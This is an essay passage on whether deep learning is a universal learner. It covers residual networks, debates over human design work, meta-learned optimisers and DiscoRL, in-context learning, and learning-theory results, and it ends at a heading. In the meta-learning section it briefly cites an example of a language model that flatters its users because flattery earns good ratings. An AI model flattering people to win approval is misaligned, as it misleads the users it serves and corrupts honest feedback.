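In 2015, Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft Research found that adding layers to a plain network could make it worse. They trained networks of 20 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. The deeper network made more errors on both the test images and the training images. Overfitting, in which a network memorises its training images instead of learning what they have in common, would not explain the extra training errors.

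The 56-layer network could have matched the 20-layer network's training error by copying its layers and using the other 36 to pass the values along unchanged. Gradient descent didn't find this solution or one as good. Residual connections make it easy to reach, because a block passes its input along unchanged when its correction is zero. Merity (2016), in *In deep learning, architecture engineering is the new feature engineering*, described residual networks as a way around the inability of deep networks to do nothing when that would be best.

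The researchers then compared networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The extra layers raised the error on held-out images from 27.9% to 28.5% in plain networks, but lowered it from 27.9% to 25.0% in networks with shortcuts. The shortcuts added no weights, so they didn't reduce the error by making the network larger.

Kaiming He and his colleagues doubted that vanishing gradients explained this result, though people often cite the experiment as a demonstration of them. Their plain networks used batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training, and they checked that the gradients stayed at a healthy size. So a deep network can fail in at least two ways. The error signal can vanish as it passes back through the layers, or it can arrive intact and still lead to a worse solution than the network could represent.

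Still, these results don't establish that most members of the design space learn badly. The plain 34-layer network was disappointing, but it worked nearly as well as the shallower one. "Most" also has no clear meaning until someone specifies how to draw a network at random. Small changes to a successful design may often leave it working, while deep stacks of arbitrary layers will usually fail, for the reason given by the arithmetic on slopes. The design-space argument depends only on the failure of arbitrary deep stacks, because early researchers had no successful deep design to start from.

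### Where the human work went

A week after Sutton published "The Bitter Lesson", Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that it was "sleight of hand" to say that AI succeeds without people, because researchers had moved the human work to other parts of the process and stopped counting it. People design the part of a convolutional network that lets it recognise an object anywhere in the frame. For most problems, they also have to choose a specific architecture and training regime. They assemble the datasets and put knowledge into the labels.

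One of his examples is a network for self-driving cars that misread a stop sign with some tape on it as a 45 mph speed-limit sign. A person wouldn't make this mistake, because stop signs are red and speed-limit signs are white. But the colour that a camera records also depends on the lighting. People correct for this automatically, an ability called colour constancy, which the network hadn't learned from tens of millions of training images. George (2017), in *What Can the Brain Teach Us About Building Artificial Intelligence?*, reports a similar weakness in a network that played the video game Breakout at a supposedly human level. It played much worse when the brightness of the screen was changed.

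Neither case rules out that more varied data could have solved the problem. Brooks anticipated that reply and said that collecting and labelling such data would put as much human knowledge into the system as building in colour constancy directly. This is a good point about labelled photographs, but it applies less well to the text that language models learn from. People wrote most of that text for other purposes, so engineers get the knowledge in it without working it out themselves.

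Merity had made a similar argument about architectures three years earlier. In 2012, a convolutional network won the ImageNet contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Its first layer had learned to detect edges by itself. But people had fixed the patch size for each layer and how locations share weights, and the network could not change either. Merity considered every such decision a hard-coded feature.

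A convolutional network applies the same detectors across the whole image, and Merity used the video game Dota 2 to illustrate the drawback. Its screen shows a view of the game world surrounded by a small map and various counters. A detector that reads the numbers in the counters is useless in most of the main view, and the map would probably need smaller patches. An engineer could instead start with a fully connected network and penalise unnecessary connections, but Merity pointed out that the penalty is also outside knowledge. There was also no standard way for a network to learn to share weights.

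Brooks and Merity show that people still do design work, but they don't show that people do as much of it as before. Merity himself says that designing architectures is more general than designing features, and past examples support him. Edge detectors were useful only for images, but engineers used the LSTM for speech, handwriting and translation. Residual connections appear in image networks and in every layer of the transformer. If one idea is used in a thousand applications, each application needs much less human work than before, even if the idea was hard to find.

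Brooks would also count electricity, hardware and money. He compared the 2,500 watts that a self-driving car's computers need with the brain's 20, and thought the growing cost of training was unsustainable. Companies have since trained far larger networks despite the cost. But his complaint that most university departments would be unable to afford such work was reasonable.

### Insight, trial and error

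Brooks's list leaves out how people arrive at a design. According to *DeepArchitect* (2017), which presents a tool for automating some of this work, an expert would typically specify one model, train it, look at its score and use intuition to decide what to try next. According to Scientific American's *Springtime for AI*, no universal learning algorithm exists, so researchers have to find the right one for a task by experimenting rather than deriving it.

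Researchers have also found designs through analysis, not just trial and error. Hochreiter worked out why recurrent networks failed before he helped design the LSTM, a recurrent network that avoided the problem. Because of that analysis, he and his co-author could look for a path along which the slope stays close to 1, instead of training thousands of random architectures. ReLU's success, by contrast, surprised the people who used it. A machine that took over the search could use brute force to make discoveries like ReLU, but to match the LSTM's inventors it would also need to diagnose failures.

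People also decide what counts as success. *The Wrong Classroom* (Bailey, 2019) describes a Facebook experiment in which researchers trained bots to negotiate over how to divide a set of items. The researchers wanted the bots to learn to communicate in coherent English and assumed that the task would require it, but the bots learned to negotiate without it. An automated search for a better network would have had the same problem if it had used the same score. *Automated Deep Learning* (2021) stresses that designing a network is only one stage of the work. In practical applications, engineers often have to redo earlier stages.

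### What the view implies for automated research

In his 2021 essay *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steve Byrnes expects people to design the learning algorithm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Some other researchers expect an automated search to discover that algorithm, much as evolution discovered the brain. His reason is that people invented, understood and programmed every learning algorithm he can think of, including convolutional networks. People also wrote the complicated combination of learning techniques in AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, except perhaps the values of some settings.

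Byrnes also gives a reason to expect this pattern to continue. Automated search works best for programs that need little compute to run and are too complicated for a person to write. An image classifier, for example, can run thousands of times a second and has to capture countless details about what trucks and other objects look like. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may need weeks on a supercomputer, and it rests on a few simple principles that people can work out, such as that things tend to be localised in time and space.

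At 1,000 runs a second, a million runs of a classifier take about 17 minutes, whereas a million training runs of one week each would occupy a supercomputer for about 19,000 years.

But a search doesn't have to test every idea at full size. Human researchers usually try an idea on a small network first, and an automated search can do the same, though in both cases the result may not hold for a large network. The point about simplicity also supports the other side, since Cannell argued that short designs are easier to find.

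GPT-3 complicates Byrnes's argument. He admits that the trained model does a sort of learning while it processes text, and that gradient descent produced this ability. He doesn't count it, because he doubts that this kind of learning would be enough for AGI on its own. He may be right about that, but an automated search has still produced a way of learning that nobody designed.

He expects automated searches to help by adjusting things like the number of layers and the learning rate within a design that people understand. He rejects a search that does most of the design work and leaves people with a black box. He describes ordinary engineering as studying how something works, forming hypotheses and testing them, and his argument is compatible with machines doing this kind of research.

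A search that starts from scratch also needs someone to specify the space it will search. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, a forecast of when AGI will arrive, used the amount of computation that evolution performed as one of its reference points. If repeating evolution's search would be enough to produce AGI, that amount is an upper limit on the compute required. According to the judges of a contest for criticisms, *a review of the bio anchors report* objected that nobody knows how to specify a space of architectures that contains a suitable one and that a computer could search efficiently. Without such a space, the upper limit may not hold.

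George adds that evolution started with some built-in assumptions about the world, because organisms were made of proteins and cells that obeyed the physics of the world they had to survive in. He thinks a search without any such assumptions would be much harder than biological evolution and perhaps infeasible. This is a strong objection to starting from nothing, but a modern search could start from attention, gates and residual connections.

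### Does the search still need people?

Supporters of the universal-learner view can accept nearly all of this history and reply that the hard design work is done. The evidence on gradients fits that reply fairly well. Vanishing gradients are a problem for deep networks of any kind, whether they process photographs or text, so one solution can work for all of them. Convolution, by contrast, relies on facts about images. If the main obstacle was ease of learning, people may have needed to remove it only once, in which case the resulting design is itself a general-purpose learner.

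The transformer's dominance also supports the reply. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* cites a survey which found that the top ten models on each major benchmark all contained a transformer. But people have kept redesigning the parts within the transformer's overall structure. Dubach also reports that over 60% of the frontier models released in 2025 used a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token.

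The dominance of one design doesn't prove that it is the best. Llion Jones, one of the transformer's inventors, thinks researchers have concentrated on it so heavily that the field is stuck in a "local minimum", according to *The Post-Transformer Era*. A local minimum is a point that looks best only because everything close to it is worse. Brooks warned in 2019 that special-purpose chips would tie the field to particular kinds of network. If engineers build chips for the transformer, a rival design will look slow on them even if it learns better.

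It is hard to guess from the past how many more inventions the field needs. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that AGI could be close even if it needs a new paradigm. His list of landmark discoveries on the way to modern language models has about six entries, and four date from 2010 or later: modern deep learning, the transformer, training on human feedback, and reasoning at length before answering. On that list, a major invention now arrives every few years. But the list omits backpropagation, the LSTM and residual connections, and including them would make progress look more dependent on a steady supply of human ideas.

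This doesn't settle whether the ideas have to come from people. The record that Byrnes cites would look the same whether machines were incapable of inventing learning algorithms or just weren't good enough yet. The design-space argument does establish the weaker claim that skill at a task doesn't automatically include skill at designing learners. For example, a network that labels photographs can't design a better one. A language model trained on research papers and code is a less clear case, because its training data covers network design.

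Andy Kitchen replied to both Sutton and Brooks in "A Meta Lesson", which Bailey summarises, and took a position between theirs. He thought human ingenuity and massive computation were both necessary, and that researchers should use them to build systems that learn better ways of learning.

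## The case that machines can learn to design learners

On the third view, deep learning needs design, but machines will do the designing. In *AI-GAs* (2019), the computer scientist Jeff Clune set out a research programme for AI-generating algorithms, or AI-GAs, which would learn as much as possible of what researchers now build by hand, including the learning algorithm itself.

### Replacing the hand-designed parts

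Clune thinks most machine-learning research follows a "manual" path, in which researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and somebody will eventually have to combine them into a working machine. His partial list includes more than 50 blocks, such as convolution, attention and optimisers. Fifty blocks form 1,225 pairs, any of which might interact badly. The most ambitious combinations he knew of used about six to thirteen blocks.

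The alternative has three "pillars": learning architectures, learning the learning algorithms, and generating the environments in which a system learns. Clune's main argument for it is historical. Like Sutton, he cites computer vision, where learned features replaced hand-designed ones and worked better on a wider range of problems. He expects the same to happen to the other hand-designed parts of machine learning. He also points to evolution, a simple algorithm that has produced general intelligence once, though with an enormous amount of computation.

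He wasn't certain about any of this. He thought either path could reach general AI first, and he expected hand-designed systems to stay ahead in the near to middle term. The historical argument also has a gap. A network can learn features in one training run because the loss shows directly whether they help, but testing a learning algorithm requires training a model with it.

### A loop around the training loop

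Meta-learning, or learning to learn, deals with this by putting one loop inside another. The inner loop is ordinary training, in which a learner adjusts its weights θ to do a task. The outer loop adjusts the learner's own settings φ according to how well the inner loop went. For learned optimisers, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, write the outer loop's goal in roughly this form:

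minimise over φ: E_{τ∼D} [ L_τ(θ₁) + L_τ(θ₂) + … + L_τ(θ_N) ]

Here τ is a task drawn from a collection D, L_τ is the loss on that task, θ₁ to θ_N are the weights after each of N training steps, and E is the average over tasks. A good φ therefore makes the loss fall quickly on a typical task in D.

For example, the one-weight network f(x) = wx started at w = 1 and had to learn that the input 2 goes with the output 6. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the loss from 8 to 8(1 − 4η)². A person chose η before, but the outer loop can learn it. At η = 0.1, the loss after one step is 2.88, and its slope with respect to η is −38.4, so a larger η would do better. The outer loop raises η until it reaches 0.25, where a single step reduces the loss to zero.

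If the input is 1 instead of 2, the best learning rate is 1. An outer loop trained only on such tasks would settle on η = 1, which would triple the error at every step on the original task. The outer loop gives the learner an inductive bias that suits the training tasks but can be wrong for others. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* describes meta-training as giving a network a prior over tasks, with a formal connection to Bayesian inference. Researchers call the ability to work on unfamiliar tasks meta-generalisation, and achieving it is the main difficulty in everything that follows.

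Gradients in the outer loop can also vanish or explode, because backpropagating through a training run of 2,000 steps is like backpropagating through a network with 2,000 layers. Huang and colleagues avoid backpropagating through the run. They change φ slightly in random directions and their opposites, compare the losses, and move φ towards the settings with lower loss.

### Learned optimisers

A learned optimiser replaces the formula in an optimiser such as Adam with a small neural network. For each weight in the model being trained, this network takes inputs such as the current gradient and a running average of past gradients, and outputs a change to the weight.

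The best-known learned optimiser is VeLO, from 2022. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that VeLO's meta-training took 4,000 months of computing on one of Google's TPU chips, about ten times the compute used to train GPT-3. VeLO beat Adam on a wide variety of tasks but failed to generalise to models with more than 600 million parameters. *Celo* (2025) reduced meta-training to 24 GPU-hours, and *Celo2* reduced it to 4.5.

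Celo2 learned its rule from four simple tasks, in which a small network was trained for at most 2,000 steps to classify images of 8 × 8 pixels. Moudgil and colleagues then used the rule to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a million times larger than those small networks. On the language model, it did better than a well-tuned AdamW, the standard variant of Adam. On a photograph-classification task with 50,000 steps, it reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. It also matched AdamW when training agents to play Atari games.

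Celo2 weakens Byrnes's argument about how much computation it takes to search for learning algorithms. Its meta-training covered at least 40 million training steps, but the networks were so small that it finished within a working day. The rule it found still worked on a much larger model.

What people did to make it work is less encouraging for Clune. The original Celo had learned a schedule for the size of the steps as well as the update rule, and it failed on large tasks. Moudgil and colleagues took the step size away from the learned part:

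w_new = w_old − η Δ / ‖Δ‖

The small network proposes changes Δ for a whole block of weights, and dividing them by their typical size ‖Δ‖ leaves only their pattern. A person chooses the step size η, which is the part that failed to transfer in the one-weight example. The researchers tried seven values of η for each optimiser they tuned. They also evened out each update so that rare directions in it count for more, a technique borrowed from Muon, an optimiser that people designed in 2024. So the learned optimiser became more general partly because people made more of its decisions.

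Huang and colleagues improved the meta-training. Their method saves the model at the best point of a training run and often resumes from there, so the optimiser trains more on the later stages, where learned optimisers tend to fail. It also trains the optimiser to copy the updates of a hand-designed one at first, then gradually shifts the goal from imitation to lowering the loss. With Muon as the teacher, the resulting version of Celo2 beat both AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon was still the best at 1.3 billion.

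Researchers introduced learned optimisers of this kind in 2016. Ten years later, Huang and colleagues write that hand-designed optimisers still dominate in practice. Learned optimisers may yet replace them, in line with Clune's trend, but in this area people have kept inventing good designs, and the learned systems have incorporated those designs.

### A learning rule that DeepMind discovered

A stronger example comes from reinforcement learning. Human-designed algorithms in this field usually tell an agent what to predict, such as its expected future reward, and how to use the prediction to choose better actions. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) called it an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to such basic concepts. In 2025, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a machine-discovered learning rule, DiscoRL,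 in *Nature*.

A DiscoRL agent has one set of outputs that gives the probability of each action and another with no assigned meaning. A second network, the meta-network, takes the agent's outputs and rewards as input and produces targets for both sets of outputs. The agent adjusts its weights to move its outputs towards these targets. The meta-network's weights start out random, so at first the agent learns nothing useful from the targets.

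The outer loop improves the meta-network. A large population of agents learns from the same meta-network, each in its own game. The computer differentiates through the agents' updates to calculate how a small change to the meta-network would have affected their rewards, then makes a change that should increase those rewards. After many repetitions, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch.

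They ran this process on 57 Atari games to produce a rule called Disco57, and on a larger, more varied set of games to produce Disco103. Both rules could train agents in games that the outer loop had never used, such as Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. DeepMind reports that DiscoRL outperformed or was competitive with the best existing algorithms on several difficult benchmarks, and that it improved as the researchers added more varied environments. The outputs without assigned meanings carried information about upcoming large rewards and about how uncertain the agent's future choices would be, although nobody had told the agents to predict either.

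The process took a lot of compute. Gaspard (2026) reports in *GREMLIN* that Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores, and calculates that Disco57 needed about 34 billion steps of play to reach its best version.

Gaspard later used Disco103 to train small agents on six human-designed games, giving them short lists of numbers instead of images. DQN, a hand-designed algorithm that DeepMind published in 2015, scored higher on four of the six. Gaspard's agents were much smaller than DeepMind's, and they trained for only 4 million steps, so this doesn't contradict the *Nature* result. But it suggests that Disco103's advantage depends on the conditions.

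Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested Disco103, a rule meta-trained only on single agents, with partners that were also learning. They compared it with MAPPO, a standard hand-designed method for training teams. In a cooperative navigation task, MAPPO did better in short runs and Disco103 did better in runs eight times as long. In the cooking game Overcooked, MAPPO scored 18.5 with the partner it had trained with but 3.0 with unfamiliar ones, while Disco103 scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. Disco103 thus produced more flexible teammates in at least one game. These results are some of the best evidence that a learned learning rule can be useful outside the tasks it was meta-trained on.

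### Learning inside the prompt

GPT-3 can learn a task from examples in its prompt, though nobody designed it to. This is called in-context learning, and it happens without any change to the model's weights. Clune had described the same arrangement for recurrent networks, where an outer loop trains the weights and the network then learns through changes in its internal values. In a language model, pretraining is the outer loop and reading the prompt is the inner loop.

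It may seem strange that a network with fixed weights can learn, but attention can do something very close to gradient descent. Suppose a prompt contains the examples (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), and the model has to predict the output for a new input x. If a learner starts with w = 0 and takes one step of gradient descent on the two examples, its prediction is

wx = η( y₁ · x₁x + y₂ · x₂x )

This is attention without the softmax. The new input x acts as the query, the old inputs as the keys and the old outputs as the values. With the examples (1, 3) and (2, 6) and η = 0.2, the layer predicts 9 for the input 3, which matches the rule y = 3x. The value of η is part of the layer's fixed weights.

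The same layer fails if the inputs in the prompt are twice as large. Given (2, 6) and (4, 12), which follow the same rule, it predicts 36 instead of 9. Ordinary least squares, the textbook way to fit a line, would get both prompts right because it divides by the size of the inputs. The layer has an inductive bias from its training, like the optimiser with η = 1.

Real transformers have more layers than this and can learn better procedures, so experiments are needed to find out how far their in-context learning generalises. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), researchers trained transformers to learn linear functions from examples. When the training tasks were too similar, the models learned a solution that worked only for similar tasks. As the tasks became more diverse, the models switched to one that worked for the whole space of linear functions.

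Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, proved a related result for a simplified transformer with a single layer of attention. In the simplest case, some training tasks depend only on one input and others only on a second. A model trained on both kinds, unlike one trained on a single kind, can also handle tasks that mix the two inputs, even if such tasks had zero probability in training.

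New families of functions are harder. *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) reports that models trained on several families separately could learn new functions within each family but failed on combinations of families. When the training data included one particular combination, the model could handle other combinations of the same functions. The architecture could already combine functions, but the models learned to do so only when it was useful in training.

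Diversity doesn't fix everything. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) describes regression problems where classical methods extrapolate exactly and transformers fail. One cause is that attention weights can concentrate on a small part of the prompt when the data is unfamiliar, so most of the examples the model should learn from have little effect on its predictions. This failure comes partly from the human-designed attention operation.

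These experiments use simple functions, and most use small models. A large language model is trained on such varied text that many tasks that look new to a user may be mixtures of tasks it learned in training. In-context learning could then be very useful without being a universal learner, which would also explain why people find it hard to tell whether it is one.

### Who designs the outer loop?

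Critics can accept all of these results and answer that people designed the outer loop, chose what it should optimise and picked the tasks.

| Learned learner | What the outer loop found | What people chose |
|---|---|---|
| Celo2 | how to turn gradients into a pattern of weight changes | the step size, the normalisation, the borrowed step from Muon and four image tasks |
| Disco103 | what agents should predict and how they should learn from it | the form of the meta-network, the games and reward as the goal |
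| In-context learning in GPT-3 | a way to learn from examples in a prompt | the transformer, the text and next-token prediction as the goal |

The computer scientist Joel Lehman (2025) developed this objection in a commentary on DiscoRL for *Nature*. People devised what he considers the main conceptual advance, a new way of expressing a reinforcement-learning algorithm as a network. This representation gave the outer loop a space of algorithms broad enough to contain new ones and smooth enough to search. But it also ruled out radically different ideas of reinforcement learning, and he thinks including them would require new human insights. The outer loop made a long series of small improvements, which seemed to him unlikely to lead to "boundless innovation". Lehman suggested that language models that write code might search more like a community of researchers.

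Supporters of meta-learning reply that the human choices are now fewer and more general. There is good evidence that they are more general. Four tiny image tasks were enough to produce an optimiser for language models, and a rule learned from video games can train agents in games that were not used to learn it. One human decision about an outer loop can therefore replace many decisions about individual learners. The claim that the choices are fewer is weaker, since Celo2 works because researchers found out which decisions to return to humans.

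People could also automate the choice of tasks. Clune made this the purpose of his third pillar, noting that meta-learning moves the burden from designing algorithms to designing environments. His group's algorithm POET starts with a simulated robot on an easy obstacle course. It repeatedly makes a slightly changed copy of a course and keeps the copy if it is neither too hard for every robot in the population nor too easy for any of them. The best robot for the new course then starts training on it. When a robot was stuck on one course, replacing it with a robot from another course often led to better results. But POET could only vary features such as hills, gaps and tree stumps, because people had described the courses in those terms.

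To try a broader space of tasks, Gaspard replaced DiscoRL's human-designed games with games that random neural networks generate. After 225 million steps of play, the discovered rule trained better agents than an untrained rule did on all 26 test games, including six that people had designed. It still scored below DQN on those six. This was a single run on a tiny budget compared with DeepMind's, so it shows only that a learning rule can improve by training on random games. The process also still relied on human design, since Gaspard designed the form of the rewards and kept only games on which a hand-designed algorithm could beat simple patterns of actions. *DiscoGen* (2026) similarly generates tasks for systems that try to discover machine-learning algorithms.

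Adding loops can't remove every human choice. In the one-weight example, the outer loop learned η, but it needed a learning rate of its own. A third loop could learn that rate, but it would need its own too. This matters less if the choices have smaller effects with each added loop, so that almost any reasonable setting of the outermost loop works. Nobody seems to have shown that this happens. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers had done very little to compare the different approaches to meta-learning.

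The goal is the hardest choice to hand over, because an outer loop needs a measure of which learners are better. Lehman's example is a language model that flatters its users because flattery earns good ratings. A better learning algorithm would only help the model find this behaviour sooner. Clune worried instead that an ambitious goal may give the search no signal to follow. Selecting bacteria with the highest IQ scores could not breed intelligence, for example, because they would all fail the test. He preferred open-ended algorithms that keep generating new challenges and solutions without aiming directly at intelligence. He admitted that what such an algorithm should reward is a "wide open question", and he relied on people to recognise general AI when they saw it.

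## What the theorems on universal learning prove

Whether a universal learner could exist is partly a mathematical question. Some theorems seem to show that neural networks can learn anything, and others that no learner can. These theorems don't contradict each other, because they rest on different assumptions about the data, the starting weights and the computer.

### Universal approximation

Around 1990, several mathematicians proved versions of the universal approximation theorem. They showed that a network with one hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between the input and the output, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. With enough units, the network's error can be kept within any chosen margin over the whole range.

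With one input, it is easy to see why. This network of ten ReLU units approximates x² between 0 and 1:

f(x) = 0.1 ReLU(x) + 0.2 ReLU(x − 0.1) + 0.2 ReLU(x − 0.2) + … + 0.2 ReLU(x − 0.9)

Each unit bends the graph at one point, so the network's graph consists of ten straight segments that meet the curve at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The largest error is 0.0025, and a hundred units would reduce it to 0.000025.

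The theorem sets no limit on the number of units. Even if each of the 3,072 values in a 32 × 32 colour image could only be high or low, there would be more than 10⁹²⁴ possible images, too many for anyone to build a network with a separate unit for each. But many useful functions need far fewer units. If a computer can work out a yes-or-no function in T steps, a network whose size grows no faster than T² can express it, as Abbe and Sandon (2020) note in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*.

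Suitable weights often exist in a network of reasonable size, but training may not find them. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, point out that minimising the training error is NP-hard even for a network with two hidden units and labels produced by another such network. Nobody knows a fast method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists think there isn't one.

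Cryptography gives another reason to doubt that gradient descent always finds the best weights. Anyone with the secret key can compute a good cipher's output quickly, so a network of moderate size can express it. If gradient descent always succeeded, an attacker could train a network on examples of the output and predict the rest without the key.

Both arguments concern the worst case, so they are compatible with training usually working on photographs and text. But a network with more weights than training examples typically has many settings that fit them all perfectly, and Abbe and colleagues note that most of these would do terribly on new data.

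### No free lunch

In 1996, David Wolpert proved that, on average across all possible ways to label the data, every learner gets exactly 50% of unseen yes-or-no labels right. This theorem seems to rule out universal learners.

Suppose the inputs are the eight strings of three bits, from 000 to 111, and each has the label 0 or 1. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible labellings. Two learners see the labels of every input except 011 and 111, and each label they see matches the input's first bit. One learner continues the pattern and predicts 0 for 011 and 1 for 111, while the other predicts the opposite. Four of the 256 labellings agree with the six known labels.

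| True labels of 011 and 111 | Correct if the learner continues the pattern | Correct if the learner is contrarian |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Any other guess would have the same average, because each unseen input has the label 0 in half of the remaining labellings and 1 in the other half. The average is also the same whichever six labels the learner saw.

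The no free lunch theorem depends on giving all labellings equal weight, as if each label were chosen by a coin toss. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, show how strange this assumption is. After a million 1s, a learner that used it would still have to assign 0 and 1 equal probability of coming next.

A textbook version of the theorem drops the assumption. For every learner, there is some task on which it probably does badly but another learner does perfectly. This is close to what Goyal and Bengio meant when they denied that a completely general-purpose learning algorithm exists. Goldblum and colleagues reply that a learner's failures don't matter if they occur only on tasks that nobody wants to solve. So neither version rules out a universal learner.

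They also tested whether real data look like coin tosses. At most one in 512 files of random bits can be shortened by ten bits or more. With a standard compression program, they reduced collections of Amazon reviews and recorded speech to 393 megabytes and 8.4 gigabytes. When they shuffled the data first, the compressed files were larger, at 837 megabytes and 9.7 gigabytes, so the compression depended on the order of the data. If the reviews had been random bits, the chance of compressing them this much would have been less than one in 10 to the power of 1.29 billion.

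Goldblum and colleagues proved their own no-free-lunch theorem to explain why compression matters. Suppose someone assigns a million yes-or-no labels by tossing a coin. A classifier that takes 10,000 bits to describe will almost certainly save at most about 10,000 of the million bits needed to record the labels, or 1%. If it saved much more, the classifier and a list of corrections to its predictions would together be a short description of random data, which almost never exists. Real labels can have short descriptions, so learning them is possible, but the theorem doesn't establish which learner will find those descriptions.

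### A universal predictor that nobody can run

Ray Solomonoff described one such learner in the 1960s. Solomonoff induction considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the data so far. A program that is k bits long starts with weight 2^(−k), so a 20-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of a 30-bit one. The learner discards any program that contradicts the data. To predict the next bit, it combines the predictions of the remaining programs in proportion to their weights.

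The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Solomonoff's method works well on any data with low Kolmogorov complexity. If a 100-bit program generates an endless sequence of bits, the method will make at most 100 wrong predictions.

The weights add up to at most 1 at the start, if no complete program is the beginning of a longer one. Whenever the prediction is wrong, the learner discards all the programs that voted for it, which held at least half of the voting weight. Each mistake therefore cuts the total weight at least in half, so 101 mistakes would leave at most 2^(−101). But the correct program keeps its original weight of 2^(−100), so the learner can make at most 100 mistakes.

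Wolpert's theorem still applies, so the method gets half of its predictions wrong on average over all sequences. It does well on sequences that a short program can generate, and these are extremely rare among all possible ones.

No computer can carry out the method exactly. It requires determining which programs will eventually produce another bit and which will run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this in every case. A time limit for each program avoids that problem but still leaves more than a billion 30-bit programs to run.

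The ideal universal learner also has an inductive bias, because people have to choose its programming language. A rule that takes 100 bits in one language might take 10,000 in another, which raises the limit on mistakes from 100 to 10,000. The difference in length is never more than the length of a translator between the two languages, so the choice stops mattering once there is enough data, but real datasets are finite and may be too small for that.

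### Gradient descent that runs a program

Abbe and Sandon proved a result much closer to deep learning. A learner runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power n^c of the input size n. If any such learner can learn a task from examples, then stochastic gradient descent with one example per step can train some neural network of polynomial size to almost the same accuracy, also in polynomial time.

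A learning program repeatedly takes an example and updates its memory, and at the end it uses that memory to answer questions. Abbe and Sandon prove their result by constructing starting weights that make a network carry out the same steps during ordinary training.

The part of the network that does the computing represents "true" as 2 and "false" as −2. To compute AND, a unit adds two inputs and subtracts 2, which gives 2 if both are true and −2 or −6 otherwise. The unit then applies a nonlinear function that outputs 2 for everything above 1.5 and −2 for everything below −1.5. The function is flat in those regions, so the gradient for the unit's weights is zero. Vanishing gradients are normally a problem, but here they prevent training from changing the circuit.

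The other part is the memory, which stores each bit as the sign of one weight. The computing part controls whether that weight can affect the output. If it can't, its gradient is zero and the bit stays the same. If it can, and the network's answer is wrong, one step of gradient descent exactly negates the weight. This requires a learning rate so high that every update overshoots.

When the network's answer is right, the loss is at its minimum and no weight changes, so the network can't store anything. To get around this, the construction adds an input that supplies a random bit as a guess at the label. The network prepares to store the example with that label, but outputs the opposite. If the guess was right, the output is wrong, and gradient descent stores the example correctly. If the guess was wrong, the output is right and no weight changes, so the network needs about twice as many examples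 on average as the original program.

Abbe and Sandon illustrate this with parities. In a parity task, the label depends on whether a secret subset of the input bits contains an odd or an even number of 1s. Suppose 110 has the label 1 (odd) and 010 has the label 0 (even). Flipping each bit of 110 where 010 has a 1 gives 100, and combining the labels the same way gives 1, so 100 must have the label 1 even if the learner has never seen it. A learner can therefore store examples until it can build every possible input, and its label, from them. For inputs of 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ possible secret subsets, but the network needs only around 200 examples, 10,100 bits of memory to store examples, and a small counter.

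Nobody would train such a network in practice. In the basic version of the proof, it has at least 10⁷⁹ memory units, comparable to estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of these units are needed because of the nonlinear function used, and a different function would reduce the minimum to about 1,000. But Abbe and Sandon describe their settings as "in many ways unreasonable" and say that running the original program directly is far more efficient.

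### One network for every task

So far, the starting weights contain a learning program chosen for a particular kind of task. Abbe and Sandon also describe a network that doesn't need this, because it contains a meta-algorithm, a program that tries out other learning programs:

1. List every program of at most log log n bits, where n is the number of input bits.
2. Train all of them on n^c examples, and interrupt any that takes more than n^c steps on an example.
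3. Test them on another n^c examples.
4. Keep the function that the most accurate program learned.

A good learning program has some fixed length, and log log n eventually exceeds that length as n grows, so the list will then include the program. The list also has so few programs that the test is very unlikely to pick one that was merely lucky. The only thing people need to know about the task is an upper limit on the data and time it requires, which determines c.

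The theorem is correct for large enough inputs, but no real input is anywhere near large enough, because log log n grows so slowly. For n = 65,536, the base-2 logarithm is 16, and the logarithm of 16 is 4. The list then contains only the 31 programs of at most four bits, including the empty one, and hardly any useful learning algorithm is that short. To include all programs of 30 bits, n would need more than 320 million digits.

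Even so, the result supports the universal-learner view in one respect. Any proof that deep learning cannot learn some learnable task must add restrictions, such as random starting weights, limited precision or a realistic network size.

In most other respects, the theorem fits the design-space view better. The initial weights are part of the training recipe, and here they contain the whole learning algorithm. Gradient descent only provides a way to write to memory. Similarly, a computer can run any program, but someone still has to write it. The theorem proves that the design space contains extremely general learners, and Abbe and Sandon found theirs by careful design.

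The theorem also gives some support to people who expect machines to do the designing. GPT-3's in-context learning shows that training can produce weights that act as a learning algorithm. The theorem shows that such weights could in principle be very powerful, but it gives no reason to think that a search would find them.

### Why averaging hides a parity

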